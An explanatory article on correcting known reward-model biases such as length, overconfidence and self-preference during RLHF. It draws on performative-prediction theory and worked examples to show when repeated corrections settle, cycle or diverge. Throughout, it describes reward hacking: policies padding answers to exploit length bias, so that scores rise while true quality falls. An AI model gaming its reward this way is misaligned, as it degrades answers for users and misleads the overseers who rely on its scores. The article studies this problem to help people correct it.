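# Correcting for a model's known biases while training changes them

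## Why a correction for a known bias can go out of date

Developers train language models partly on scores. An overseer, either a person or a second model standing in for one, rates the model's answers, and training makes the highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Overseers have known faults, such as a tendency to favour long answers, and developers often adjust the scores to correct for them. Such a bias correction might take off a few points for length or give less credit for stated confidence. Training on the adjusted scores changes the model's answers, and the correction may no longer suit them.

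The bias toward longer answers is the easiest case to follow. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that always picking the longer answer matches the rater's choice 55.7% of the time in WebGPT, a set of about 19,600 human comparisons of answers to open questions. Training magnified this slight preference. A reward model, which is trained on such comparisons to give answers numerical scores, produced scores that correlated with length at 0.72 among answers to the same question. When a language model was trained to raise those scores, its answers went from 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 230, and length accounted for 98% of its gain in score.

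Now suppose the overseer subtracts a fixed amount from an answer's score for each token, and chose that amount by looking at padded answers of 230 tokens. Training shortens the answers, but the same penalty still applies when they reach 120 tokens. By then the padding may be gone, so that further cuts remove something the reader needs.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of this kind of overshoot in reward models. It tested five of them on school mathematics problems, comparing a wrong answer of about 180 words with a correct one that was either concise (about 170 words) or padded to nearly 480. An older reward model favoured the padded answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, were biased against length instead and could score the shorter wrong answer above the padded correct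 one.

Studies differ in how much of the loop they cover, so it matters which part each one observed. Singhal and colleagues completed the loop once. They measured the bias, tried several corrections, trained policies with them and measured the length of the answers again. The answers were usually shorter than under ordinary training but still longer than at the start. They did not then revise a correction to suit the new answers and train again. Fein and colleagues examined reward models that others had already corrected, and trained no policy.

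### From preferences to a trained policy

Researchers call the language model being trained the "policy" because they treat it as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. Training usually starts from preference data, which raters create by marking the better of two answers to the same prompt.

A reward model turns these choices into scores, usually through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then

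P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. The formula depends only on the gap between the two scores. Fitting the reward model means choosing scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

The next step trains the policy to earn high scores without straying too far from where it began. The training objective is the average score minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. A large β keeps the policy close to home. The best possible policy under this objective has an exact form, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out:

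p(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Here p₀(y) is the probability the starting model gave to answer y, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one.

Nobody can compute this policy directly for a real language model, so training algorithms move the model towards it. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) samples answers, scores them and shifts probability towards those that did better than expected, while limiting how much each update can change the model's policy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several answers to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

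*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, a method that needs no separate reward model. It rearranges the formula above to express the scores in terms of the best policy, so that r(y) equals β log(p(y)/p₀(y)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry formula cancels the prompt's term, since both answers share the prompt, and leaves a loss that trains the policy directly on the preference data. In a sense, the reward model and its faults remain, implicit in the policy's probabilities. DPO shows similar length shortcuts at larger training budgets, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

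All this describes one round of what is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Once training has changed the policy, it writes answers unlike those in the preference data, so the reward model has to score kinds of text it never saw. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes the usual remedy, in which developers sample new pairs of answers from the latest policy, collect new judgements, retrain the reward model and train the policy again. They have to decide whether to keep the old comparisons, and whether to restart from the original policy or continue from the latest one. A further round matters for a bias correction because it changes both how the policy writes and how the overseer scores.

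### Rising scores, falling quality

Overoptimisation is the stage of training at which the score keeps rising while real quality falls. Human labels would have cost too much to measure it, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the standard of true quality and labelled 100,000 comparisons with it. They trained smaller reward models on those labels, optimised policies against the smaller models, and checked the results with the large one. True quality rose at first and later declined.

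One of their methods was best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With this method, true quality followed the curve d(a − b·d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The gain grows in proportion to d and the loss in proportion to d², so quality peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at d = a/b. Reinforcement learning gave a different curve, d(a − b·log d), which also rises and then falls.

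In Gao and colleagues' experiments, true quality eventually fell under harder optimisation instead of just levelling off. They point out that this rules out a reward model whose errors are only random noise (independent and normally distributed), because true quality would then keep rising slowly, even though some of the optimisation would be wasted on the noise. A systematic error, such as giving points for length, is a plausible cause of the decline, because training can keep exploiting it. The KL penalty didn't help much in their experiments either. It acted like stopping early, and gave no extra quality at a given distance from the starting model.

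How far a developer can usefully optimize a model against a reward model depends on how much comparison data the reward model was trained on. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the exercise with a 70-billion-parameter model as the standard of quality. The achievable gain grew roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Because of the logarithm, ten times as many comparisons justify only about two more units of divergence. For scale, picking the best of 1,000 answers uses about six. A bias correction estimated from the same comparisons probably also works only over a limited range of divergence, though the experiment did not test one.

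### Three biases, and where each one sits

Verbosity, meaning length beyond what the content warrants, persists. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that average answer length on one benchmark doubled, from 1,171 tokens to 2,343, after ordinary GRPO training of Qwen3-8B against a reward model.

Overconfidence is stating more certainty than one's accuracy supports. Reward models encourage it. Fein and colleagues found that reward models' accuracy in picking the correct answer fell by an average of 22.6% when that answer opened with an admission of doubt.

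Self-preference is a judge model's tendency to score its own text above equally good text from other sources. Reward models show a similar bias. Fein and colleagues tested five, and the scores of all five correlated with how closely an answer matched the style of particular language models. The correlations were weak on average (about 0.1), but some were 0.2 to 0.4.

People use "the model's bias" to mean a bias in the reward model, the judge or the policy. Verbosity occurs in both the overseer, which gives extra points for length, and the policy, which writes long answers. It can also come from the training algorithm. *CAPE* (2025) explains that GRPO divides its learning signal by the length of the answer, so a long wrong answer gets a smaller penalty than a short wrong one. Changing the reward model would not remove this source of verbosity.

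Overconfidence also occurs in both the overseer and the policy, but it means something different in each. In the overseer, it is a preference for confident wording, which *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) traces to human raters who mark down expressions of uncertainty. In the policy, it is the gap between how sure the answers sound and how often they are right. Only the overseer has self-preference, but the size of that bias depends partly on the policy's style, so it can change when training alters that style or when a newer model takes over as judge.

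### A constant discount and a per-token penalty

Some corrections have no effect on training. Suppose a prompt has two equally good answers, A with 100 tokens and B with 300. The starting model gives each a probability of 50%, and β is 1. The reward model gives A one point and B two, so B's extra point comes entirely from length bias. The formula for the best policy gives the following results.

| Correction | Score of A | Score of B | Probability of B after training |
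|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 2.0 | 73% |
| 0.5 off every answer | 0.5 | 1.5 | 73% |
| 0.5 off per 100 tokens | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.5 off per 100 tokens, after B's lead has shrunk to 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 31% |

The constant discount does nothing because it multiplies exp(r/β) by the same factor for every answer, and Z shrinks by that factor as well. The discount can even differ from prompt to prompt, as long as all the answers to one prompt get the same. Preference data cannot reveal such a constant either, since the Bradley–Terry formula contains only gaps. (Multiplying the scores is another matter. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.)

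The per-token penalty subtracts 0.5 from A and 1.5 from B, which closes the gap and removes the incentive to write at length. Lamparth and colleagues write this kind of correction as the reward minus λ × (number of tokens / 100), where λ is the correction size, here 0.5.

The last row of the table shows a stale correction. Suppose that a new round of judgements has cut B's unearned lead from 1.0 to 0.2, but the overseer leaves λ unchanged. The penalty was exactly right before, but it now pushes the policy towards the short answer, although the two answers are equally good. Lowering λ to 0.1 would have avoided this overcorrection.

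A fixed discount matters when it applies to some answers and not others. If a judge scores its own model's text half a point too high, subtracting half a point from that text corrects a comparison with another company's model. In training, however, every answer may come from the judge's own model. Subtracting half a point from all of them then has no effect on training.

### Set once, re-estimated or continuously adjusted

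An overseer can choose λ once and keep it fixed, as Lamparth and colleagues did in their GRPO experiments, where λ stayed at 0, 4 or 8 for all 600 steps of a run. A fixed correction is simple and easy to study, but it depends entirely on the audit data, which are the answers used to choose it. A correction can look excellent on those answers and still fail to correct the bias. When Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a published length correction on five reward models, the average correlation between score and length across all answers fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, which compete with each other, it rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. No policy had yet trained on the corrected scores, so the mismatch existed before training began.

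Alternatively, the overseer can re-estimate the correction each round by measuring the bias on the latest policy's answers and updating λ before training resumes. This deals with the stale penalty in the table, but λ still lags behind the policy, because it is based on the policy that has just finished training and the next policy will adapt to it. Whether λ and the policy converge depends on how strongly each changes in response to the other.

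Continuous adjustment shortens the delay by updating the correction from batch to batch during training. The rescaling method in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* works relative to the group of answers sampled together, so what counts as long changes with the policy. But a correction that can adjust may still be close to fixed in practice. Singhal and colleagues tried a length penalty multiplied by a running average of the spread in reward scores. In principle the penalty could change from batch to batch, but they report that the spread stays fairly constant during training, and the formula did not account for how much length bias was left. On two of their three datasets, training with this penalty failed to raise the reward at all.

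Three questions apply to every such scheme. Does the correction settle, or does it keep swinging or growing from one round to the next? If it settles, does any of the bias remain? Did another bias grow in the meantime, as stated confidence did when Lamparth and colleagues penalised length?

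## When repeated correction settles, cycles or diverges

If a bank's model predicts that a loan applicant will default, the bank may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. But a traffic prediction can make itself less accurate, because drivers crowd onto the route an app recommends and slow it down. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) sets out a general theory of predictions that change what they predict. The theory applies to bias correction because an overseer who sets a correction is in effect predicting how biased the next answers will be, and training then changes those answers.

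The theory's main device is the distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of data that appears once a model with parameters θ is in use. Ordinary machine learning assumes instead that the data would be the same whichever model the developer chose.

Developers usually deal with changed data by retraining. Perdomo and colleagues call the idealised version repeated risk minimisation, where "risk" means a model's average loss, or error:

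θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θₜ).

Each round of retraining produces the model that best fits the data generated under the previous one. A performatively stable point is a model that retraining leaves unchanged because it already best fits its own data. A performatively optimal point is the model with the lowest loss when each candidate is evaluated on the data it would itself produce. Collecting data under the current model and retraining shows whether it is stable. Optimality is much harder to check because it depends on data that other models would have produced.

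Stable and optimal models can differ even when forecasting a coin toss. Suppose the forecast chance of heads is ½ + θx, where the feature x is either +1 or −1, and the true chance is ½ + μx + εθx, so that a more extreme forecast makes the coin more lopsided. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε), while the optimal model under squared error has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). Let μ and ε both be 0.2. When x is +1, the stable model forecasts heads with 75% probability, and heads comes up 75% of the time. The optimal model forecasts 83%, and heads comes up 77% of the time. Its forecasts are too extreme, but they make the coin more predictable, which lowers the average error. In *Performative Prediction*, a later survey of the field, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call this "steering" as opposed to learning. They compare stable points to echo chambers, since the data at a stable point give no reason to change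 the model, although a better one may exist.

### A worked example with surplus tokens

The following illustration uses invented numbers. A policy writes answers with 100 surplus tokens, meaning tokens that the content doesn't need. The overseer applies a length correction λ, measured here by the number of surplus tokens it is supposed to remove. After training, the remaining bias is

b = 100 − kλ,

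where k is the response strength. If k is 1, the correction works exactly as intended. If k is 0.5, the policy sheds half as many tokens as the overseer expected. If k is 1.5 it overreacts, and b can become negative, which means that answers are too short.

After each round the overseer measures b and resets λ to that number. Starting from λ = 0, the surplus develops as follows.

| Response strength k | Surplus tokens, round by round | Outcome |
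|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100, 50, 75, 62.5, 68.8 | Settles near 67 |
| 1 | 100, 0, 100, 0, 100 | Alternates forever |
| 1.5 | 100, −50, 175, −162.5, 343.8 | Swings grow without limit |
| −0.5 | 100, 150, 175, 187.5, 193.8 | Settles at 200 |

In the second row, where k = 1, the correction works as the overseer intended and removes all the padding in the second round. The overseer then measures a bias of zero, concludes that no correction is necessary and drops it, and the padding returns. The mistake is to treat the measured bias as if the policy had trained without a correction.

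In general, the loop has one resting point, at b = 100/(1 + k), and each round multiplies the distance from it by −k. A positive k makes the surplus jump from one side of the resting point to the other, and a k above 1 makes the jumps grow. A negative k means the correction increases the bias. With k = −0.5, the surplus settles smoothly at twice its starting value. An overseer who saw only that the surplus had stopped changing might think the correction had worked.

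### The convergence theorem

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. The condition involves three numbers, and the shape of the loss determines how weak the response must be.

If two models are a distance d apart, the data distributions they produce differ by at most εd, where ε is the sensitivity. In the theorem, this difference is the earth mover's distance, the least work (probability moved times distance moved) needed to turn one distribution into the other.

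The other two numbers describe the loss, which can be pictured as a bowl with the best model at the bottom. Strong convexity, γ, is the bowl's minimum curvature. When new data tilt the bowl, its lowest point barely moves if the bowl is steep but moves far if it is nearly flat. Smoothness, L (β in the original paper), limits how much a given change in the data can tilt the bowl.

If ε < γ/L, repeated risk minimisation converges to a single stable point from any starting model. After t rounds, the model's distance from that point is at most (εL/γ)ᵗ times the initial distance. The proof compares the results of retraining after two different models, θ and φ, have been in use. Here G(θ) is the model that retraining produces from θ's data, and ‖θ − φ‖ is the distance between θ and φ.

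1. The two sets of data differ by at most ε‖θ − φ‖, by the definition of sensitivity.
2. At any given model, the slope of the average loss therefore differs between the two sets by at most Lε‖θ − φ‖.
3. G(φ) minimises the loss on φ's data, so the slope there is zero. On θ's data, the slope at the same place is at most Lε‖θ − φ‖.
4. Strong convexity makes the slope at a distance r from the minimum at least γr. On θ's data the minimum is G(θ), so γ‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ Lε‖θ − φ‖.

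Dividing by γ shows that one round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εL/γ. If that factor is below 1, Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that exactly one stable point exists and that repeated retraining converges to it from any starting model.

The surplus-token loop is a simple case of this. The correction λ is the model, the measured bias b is the data, and the loss is the squared error (b − λ)². For this loss, γ and L are both 2, and ε is |k|, so the condition becomes |k| < 1, which agrees with the table.

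Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the three conditions fails. The need for strong convexity is perhaps the least obvious. In their counterexample, the loss is linear in θ, which is confined between −1 and 1, so the best fit always lies at one end of the range. The data lean slightly towards whichever end the last model chose, which makes the other end the better fit. The model therefore alternates between 1 and −1, however small ε is. An overseer who can only switch a penalty fully on or off could get into a similar cycle.

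Retraining can also fail to settle when the outcome responds abruptly to the prediction. In another of their examples, the outcome is 1 if the prediction is below ½ and 0 otherwise. No stable point exists, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0. Response length could cycle in the same way if a policy kept its padding under a mild penalty and dropped all of it once the penalty passed some threshold.

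### Three ways to calm an overreacting policy

Suppose k is 1.5, so that resetting λ in full diverges. The overseer could instead move λ only a fraction η of the way to the newly measured bias. It could shrink the estimate by dividing it by 1 + δ. Or it could keep the current correction and add η times the remaining bias. The table shows each rule with η = 0.5 or δ = 1.

| Rule for the next λ | Values of λ | λ settles at | Surplus left | Settles if |
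|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 0, 100, −50, 175 | Never | – | k is between −1 and 1 |
| λ + η(b − λ) | 0, 50, 37.5, 40.6 | 40 | 40 | η(1 + k) is between 0 and 2 |
| b/(1 + δ) | 0, 50, 12.5, 40.6 | 28.6 | 57.1 | k is between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ |
| λ + ηb | 0, 50, 62.5, 65.6 | 66.7 | 0 | ηk is between 0 and 2 |

All three remedies begin with a correction λ of 50, which leaves a surplus of 25 tokens, but they use that measurement differently. Under the first, the overseer compares 25 with the current λ of 50, decides that 50 was too much, and lowers it to 37.5. Under the second, the overseer halves the 25 and sets λ to 12.5. Only the third has the overseer treat the 25 tokens as bias that remains after the current correction, and raise λ to 62.5.

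A stable correction can therefore still leave bias. Under the full reset and the partial reset, λ stops moving when it equals the measured bias. Neither rule can settle at zero bias, because λ would then have to be zero too, and with no correction the surplus is 100. Shrinking the estimate leaves more bias, because λ settles at only half the remaining bias and so corrects less. The additive rule stops only when b is zero, which happens at a correction of 100/k, or about 66.7. A full reset from that point would set λ to zero in the next round.

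The example also shows that a "performatively optimal" correction can leave the model biased. If the loss is (b − λ)², the correction of 40 is both stable and optimal because it perfectly predicts the remaining bias of 40 tokens. But the overseer wanted short answers, and this loss only rewards predicting their length accurately. Changing the loss to b² would make 66.7 the optimal correction.

The additive rule also has weaknesses. If k is negative, a positive η makes the bias grow every round, so the overseer has to know which way the policy responds. If each update uses the bias from one round earlier, ηk has to stay below 1 instead of 2 for the bias to settle. The rule also removes only the bias that the overseer measures. If the overseer always underestimates the surplus by 10 tokens, λ will settle with 10 surplus tokens still there.

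At k = 1.5 the response is too strong for the general theorem to apply, yet half steps still settle. The theorem relies on sensitivity, which measures the size of the response but not its direction, and partial steps work here because of the direction. Raising λ lowers the measured bias, so a full correction can overshoot, and smaller steps prevent that. If k were −1.5, each increase in λ would raise the measured bias by more than the increase itself, and λ would diverge at any step size, only more slowly with small steps.

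General theorems about small steps must cover the worse direction. Perdomo and colleagues proved convergence for a single gradient step per round, but under a stricter limit on ε than for full retraining. Later work, reviewed by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, raised the limit to γ/L, the same as for full retraining. They explain that below this limit, the gradient on current data is always within 90 degrees of the gradient on the stable point's data, so a small enough step still makes progress.

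### Stable signals, and how to measure the response

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studied loops that behave like the surplus-token example. In his running example a video platform predicts how long people will watch each video. Watch time depends partly on the video's quality and partly on the prediction, because the platform gives more prominence to videos with high predictions. He writes the average outcome as αf* + βh. Here f* is the stable signal, the part that the model does not affect (quality, in this case), h is the prediction in use, and β is the feedback coefficient. Retraining with squared error and a penalty δ on large predictions then gives an affine recursion, which means a multiple of the last prediction plus a constant term:

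fₜ₊₁ = (αf* + βfₜ)/(1 + δ).

The surplus-token loop is the same recursion with λ in place of f, the original 100 tokens in place of αf*, and −k in place of β. Hardt shows that, unless it starts at the fixed point, the recursion converges exactly when |β| < 1 + δ. The sign of β doesn't matter, so the result also covers corrections that reduce a bias, for which β is negative. With k = 1.5, any δ above 0.5 is enough for convergence. Developers normally use such a penalty, called regularisation, to stop a model from fitting noise, but here it helps the loop converge.

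According to Hardt, the feedback preserves the direction of the stable signal but not its size. To apply this to bias correction, suppose that essays start with 200 surplus tokens and programming answers with 50, that k is 0.5 for both, and that the overseer resets each correction separately. The two corrections settle at 133 and 33. They keep the original ratio of four to one, so the overseer can still tell which kind of answer has more padding, but each is a third too small as an estimate of the original surplus. If k differs between the two kinds of answer, the ratio changes too. If k were 1.5 for essays, the essay correction would diverge while the other settled.

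Two successive updates are enough to measure the feedback coefficient k, even if the loop is not converging. Dividing the second change in f by the first and multiplying by 1 + δ gives −k. Under the full reset with k = 1.5, δ is zero and λ goes from 0 to 100 to −50. The changes are 100 and −150, so their ratio is −1.5 and k is 1.5. The same data give the original surplus of 100. The overseer can then calculate the unbiased correction, 100/1.5 or about 66.7, and apply it at once. Hardt instead uses the estimate to jump to the stable point, which in this example would be 40 and leave 40 surplus tokens.

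The shortcut is reliable only if nothing else changes between the two updates. Suppose a different mix of prompts lowers the original surplus from 100 to 80 after the first measurement. The next measurement is then −70 instead of −50, and the overseer estimates k as 1.7. It would set λ to about 59, making answers about 8 tokens too short. Hardt points out this limit: when the stable part or the feedback drifts, the ratio of two changes no longer isolates the feedback. Drift is somewhat less of a problem for convergence. If |β| stays below 1 + δ by a fixed margin in every round, the effect of the starting point dies away. The predictions may still change as conditions drift, and if the drift is periodic, they end up in a repeating cycle.

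Some of Hardt's results assume positive feedback, meaning a β of zero or more, and do not carry over to a correction that reduces a bias. The main one is that normalisation, which rescales the prediction to a fixed size after every round, recovers the direction of the stable signal however strong the feedback is. If the feedback is negative and stronger than the signal, the prediction can instead flip between the right direction and its exact opposite. Normalisation would also be of little use for a single number like λ, because it keeps only the sign of the correction. Hardt's extension of the theorem to feedback that varies by direction and over time also assumes that feedback along the stable signal is not negative. His analysis of language models that train on a mixture of real text and their own output makes the same assumption, because the share of model-written text cannot be negative.

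For training that takes one small step on one new example per round, a convergence result requires only that 1 + δ − β be positive, besides technical conditions on the data and the step sizes. Negative feedback has the advantage of always meeting this requirement, since −β is k for a correction that reduces the bias. With small enough steps, training will therefore settle however strongly the policy reacts, though still at the biased stable point.

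### Several overseers, large steps and chaos

Several corrections may target the same fault. Suppose three overseers each apply a length correction to the surplus-token policy, each with a response strength k of 0.5. With only one of these corrections, the surplus would settle near 67 tokens. If all three overseers reset their corrections to the measured bias at the same time, the policy responds to the sum, so the combined k is 1.5 and the swings grow.

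Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, analysed a related setting in which several learners predict the same outcome and each learner's prediction pushes the outcome the other way. Each learner gives a set of features positive weights that add up to one, and in each round it multiplies them by exponential factors that favour the features that would have reduced the error. The stable point is also optimal, and learners that take small enough steps reach it from any positive starting weights, given some technical conditions.

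With a fixed step size, the outcome depends on the learners' total influence on the data. Piliouras and Yu prove that once this influence is large enough, the process becomes Li–Yorke chaotic. This means it has cycles of every length and an uncountable set of starting points such that the paths from any two of them repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and separate again. This can happen with only two features, or with a single learner that has enough influence. For any fixed step size, however small, adding more learners eventually makes the process chaotic.

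They also simulated one learner with a stable point at 0.7. The weight on the first feature settled there with small steps, but never settled with a step size of 0.05 and an influence of 14. Starting from 0.2, their formula gives weights of 0.998, 0.838, 0.394 and 0.985 in the next four rounds. The irregular movement persisted when the learner had only noisy estimates of the slope.

The surplus-token loop cannot become chaotic, because it is linear and has no limits, so its swings just grow. Real corrections have limits, and an answer cannot have fewer than zero tokens. If the overseer keeps λ between 0 and 100, for example, the diverging case with k = 1.5 becomes a regular cycle, with λ alternating between 0 and 100 and the surplus between 100 and −50. In practice, overreaction may therefore look like steady oscillation or erratic noise rather than obviously growing swings.

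### Using the whole history

Past the threshold, a stable model can be hard to find. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites a recent proof that computing a single stable model is PPAD-hard in this case, even when the loss is strongly convex and smooth. PPAD is a class of fixed-point problems that computer scientists think have no efficient general method. If the data respond to the model in jumps, a stable model may not exist.

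Their solution is to choose at random among the models from all past rounds. They prove that this mixture is approximately stable if the models come from a "no-regret" algorithm, and that the approximation improves with more rounds. No regret means that, averaged over rounds, the algorithm's loss ends up no worse than that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. The proof requires no assumption about how the data respond to the model. For strongly convex losses, one suitable algorithm is to retrain on all the data so far instead of only the latest batch. In the earlier example where retraining gave 1, 0, 1, 0, this brings the prediction to ½, which is also optimal.

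For the surplus-token policy, retraining on the whole history means setting λ to the average of all past measurements. With k = 1.5, λ goes 0, 100, 25, 37.5, 39.1 and settles at 40. Each new measurement counts for less, so averaging works like taking a smaller step each round. It therefore leaves the same 40 surplus tokens as moving halfway.

Not every mixture is stable. When k is 1 and λ alternates between 0 and 100, the correction misses the measured bias by 100 tokens every time. A constant λ of 50 would have missed the same measurements by only 50, so the alternating corrections have high regret. The positive result does not contradict the chaos that Piliouras and Yu found, because their learners keep a fixed step size, while the step sizes that Farina and Perdomo use for gradient descent shrink over time. The guarantee covers the mixture as a whole, so it does not apply to an overseer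 who simply uses the latest correction.

### Settling in the wrong place, or not quite settling

Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models lie close together if the data respond weakly to the model. The distance between them is at most 2εL_z/γ, where L_z limits how fast the loss can change with the data. Kabra and Patel (2024) find in *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* that retraining can still settle on a clearly inferior model, even under simple shifts.

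In one example, retraining fits a single number θ to data whose average and spread both change in proportion to θ. If only the average changes, the stable point is optimal, as in the surplus-token example. If the spread changes too, the loss at the stable point exceeds the lowest possible loss by a fraction σ²/(1 − μ)², where σ is the change in spread per unit of θ and μ is the change in the average per unit of θ. Retraining doesn't reach the lowest loss because it fits θ to the average of the current data and treats their spread as fixed, although a different θ would have produced less scattered data.

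The direction of the feedback also matters. Suppose each extra unit of correction adds half a token to the spread of surplus length, so σ is 0.5. If the correction lowers the average surplus by half a token per unit, μ is −0.5 and the loss is 11% above the minimum. If it raises the average surplus by the same amount, μ is 0.5 and the loss is twice the minimum. Kabra and Patel prove that adding a penalty of the right size leads retraining to the optimum, but they acknowledge that choosing the size requires a good estimate of how the data respond.

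The basic theorem assumes that the developer sees the entire distribution each round, but a real overseer measures a limited number of answers. Kabra and Patel also show that with the same sample size every round, retraining never quite converges. It keeps fluctuating around the stable point, with a variance equal to the sampling variance divided by 1 − μ². Suppose the overseer measures 100 answers per round and surplus length has a standard deviation of 200 tokens across answers. Each round's average then has a typical error of 20 tokens. The correction keeps fluctuating around its stable value by about 23 tokens with k = 0.5, and by about 46 with k = 0.9. A loop that should settle in theory can therefore look as if it is still oscillating.

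Either larger samples in later rounds or a growing penalty on moving away from the previous model removes the leftover error. For squared error, the penalty acts as a smaller step size. A penalty of 1 means moving halfway to the new fit, and a penalty of 9 means moving a tenth of the way. A larger penalty therefore also slows the response if the bias really changes.

Some overseers may care less about where the correction settles than about keeping the fault below a tolerable level throughout. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) designed a procedure for this in *Performative Risk Control* and tested it on predicting credit default. The procedure starts from the safest possible threshold and only loosens it. For each looser threshold, it adds up the measured loss, an allowance for sampling error, and an allowance for how the data will respond, which grows with the size of the move. It then picks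 the loosest threshold whose total stays within the limit, and stops once the next move would be too small to matter.

The procedure keeps every round within the limit with high probability, but the user has to set an upper bound on the sensitivity in advance. It also assumes that a stricter threshold never increases the loss. Length penalties break that assumption if the loss counts missing content, because too strong a penalty removes content the reader needs.

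With a distribution map, the data depend only on the current model and respond fully to it before the next one arrives. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes versions in which only part of the population reacts in each round. In the surplus-token example, a slow response stabilises the loop. If each round of training covers only half the distance to the policy's eventual length, a full reset at k = 1.5 gives 100, 25, 43.8 and 39.1 surplus tokens, and settles at 40. The slow response also makes an estimate of k from two updates too low. The correction changes by −75 and then by 18.8, which gives an estimate of 0.25 instead of 1.5, and a correction based on that estimate would be far too strong once the policy had fully responded.

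Evidence from real deployments is scarce. Kehrenberg and colleagues knew of no study that had built a distribution map by deploying a series of models and recording the data that followed each one. Most experiments add a simulated reaction to a real dataset. For example, Perdomo and colleagues tested credit scoring by combining real borrowers' records with a formula for how borrowers would adjust their finances to get a loan. Such tests can confirm that the mathematics works when the response has the assumed form, but they cannot show how strongly a language model responds to a correction. The original theorem also requires a strongly convex loss, which neural networks lack. For smooth, non-convex losses, one later result guarantees only that training will reach a point where the slope of the loss on the model's own data is small. Kehrenberg and colleagues also review a proof that retraining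 converges under conditions on the model's outputs instead of its parameters. Neural networks meet that version of the convexity condition much more easily, but the proof still assumes a limit on how strongly the data respond to the model.

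## Retraining the reward model on each new policy

In the surplus-token example, the overseer measured a bias and chose λ to offset it. Developers who run RLHF in rounds often retrain the reward model on comparisons of the latest policy's answers instead, without identifying any bias. If the old reward model rewarded padding and raters now mark padded answers down, the new one will reward padding less. This implicit correction in principle covers every fault that affects the raters' new choices, including faults that nobody has noticed.

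### Why old comparisons are not enough

Suppose an answer's quality depends only on its length and peaks at 300 tokens, and a simple reward model can only add or subtract a fixed number of points per token. If it is trained on answers of about 200 tokens, it learns that longer is better, which is true of those answers. Training then takes the policy past 300 tokens, where longer is worse, but the reward model still gives points for length. More comparisons of 200-token answers wouldn't help, because longer answers are better in that range.

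Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) give a general argument for retraining in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Let θ° be the parameters that best fit comparisons of the original policy's answers, and θ* those that best fit comparisons of the current policy's answers. By definition, θ° cannot do better than θ* on the current answers, and it usually does worse. Unlimited data from the original policy would lead to θ°, so this gap remains however many old comparisons the developer has. It would disappear only if the reward model could represent the rater's preferences exactly.

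The developer can reweight the old comparisons instead of collecting new answers and labels. If the current policy is three times as likely as the original to write one answer in a pair and twice as likely to write the other, that pair counts six times. The developer has to know how likely the original policy was to write each answer, and a few pairs with huge weights can dominate the result.

Ackermann and colleagues tested the method with an 8-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. On a summarisation task, a 1-billion-parameter policy trained with ordinary PPO beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time. With two reweighted retrainings of its reward model, that rose to 73.6%. The gain on a chatbot task was smaller, from 21.3% to 24.5%.

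It is less clear how much of this came from the reweighting. To keep the weights from varying too much, they raised each one to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into 1.014. Their method also changes the KL penalty to hold the policy near its most recent version instead of the original. In a comparison using one random seed, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5% with the original reward model. The full method reached 68.6% after one retraining and 71.7% after two.

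### Four rounds with a simulated rater

Wolf and colleagues collected new comparisons in each of four rounds. The latest policy generated pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, a 7-billion-parameter reward model chose the better answer in each pair, and a small reward model learned from those choices. The policy then trained against the small model for 6,000 steps of PPO. The large model took the place of human raters, and its scores also served as the measure of true quality. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the small reward models had 70 million or 160 million. The researchers ran most configurations with eight random seeds and one with four.

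Overoptimisation decreased over successive rounds. In the first round, the true score fell below zero once the KL divergence from the original policy passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the original each time kept a positive true score at high divergence, regardless of which comparisons their reward models were trained on. Gains flattened after about three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth under every design.

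An average score can hide disagreement about the highest-scoring answers, which matter most because training moves the policy towards them. Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared the full distributions of scores from the small and large models, after rescaling both to the same mean and spread. The distributions grew more alike as training moved the policy towards the kind of answers in the latest comparisons, then diverged again as the policy moved further. Each retraining therefore seems to correct the scores mainly for the kinds of answers the previous policy produced, and the next policy can still produce different ones.

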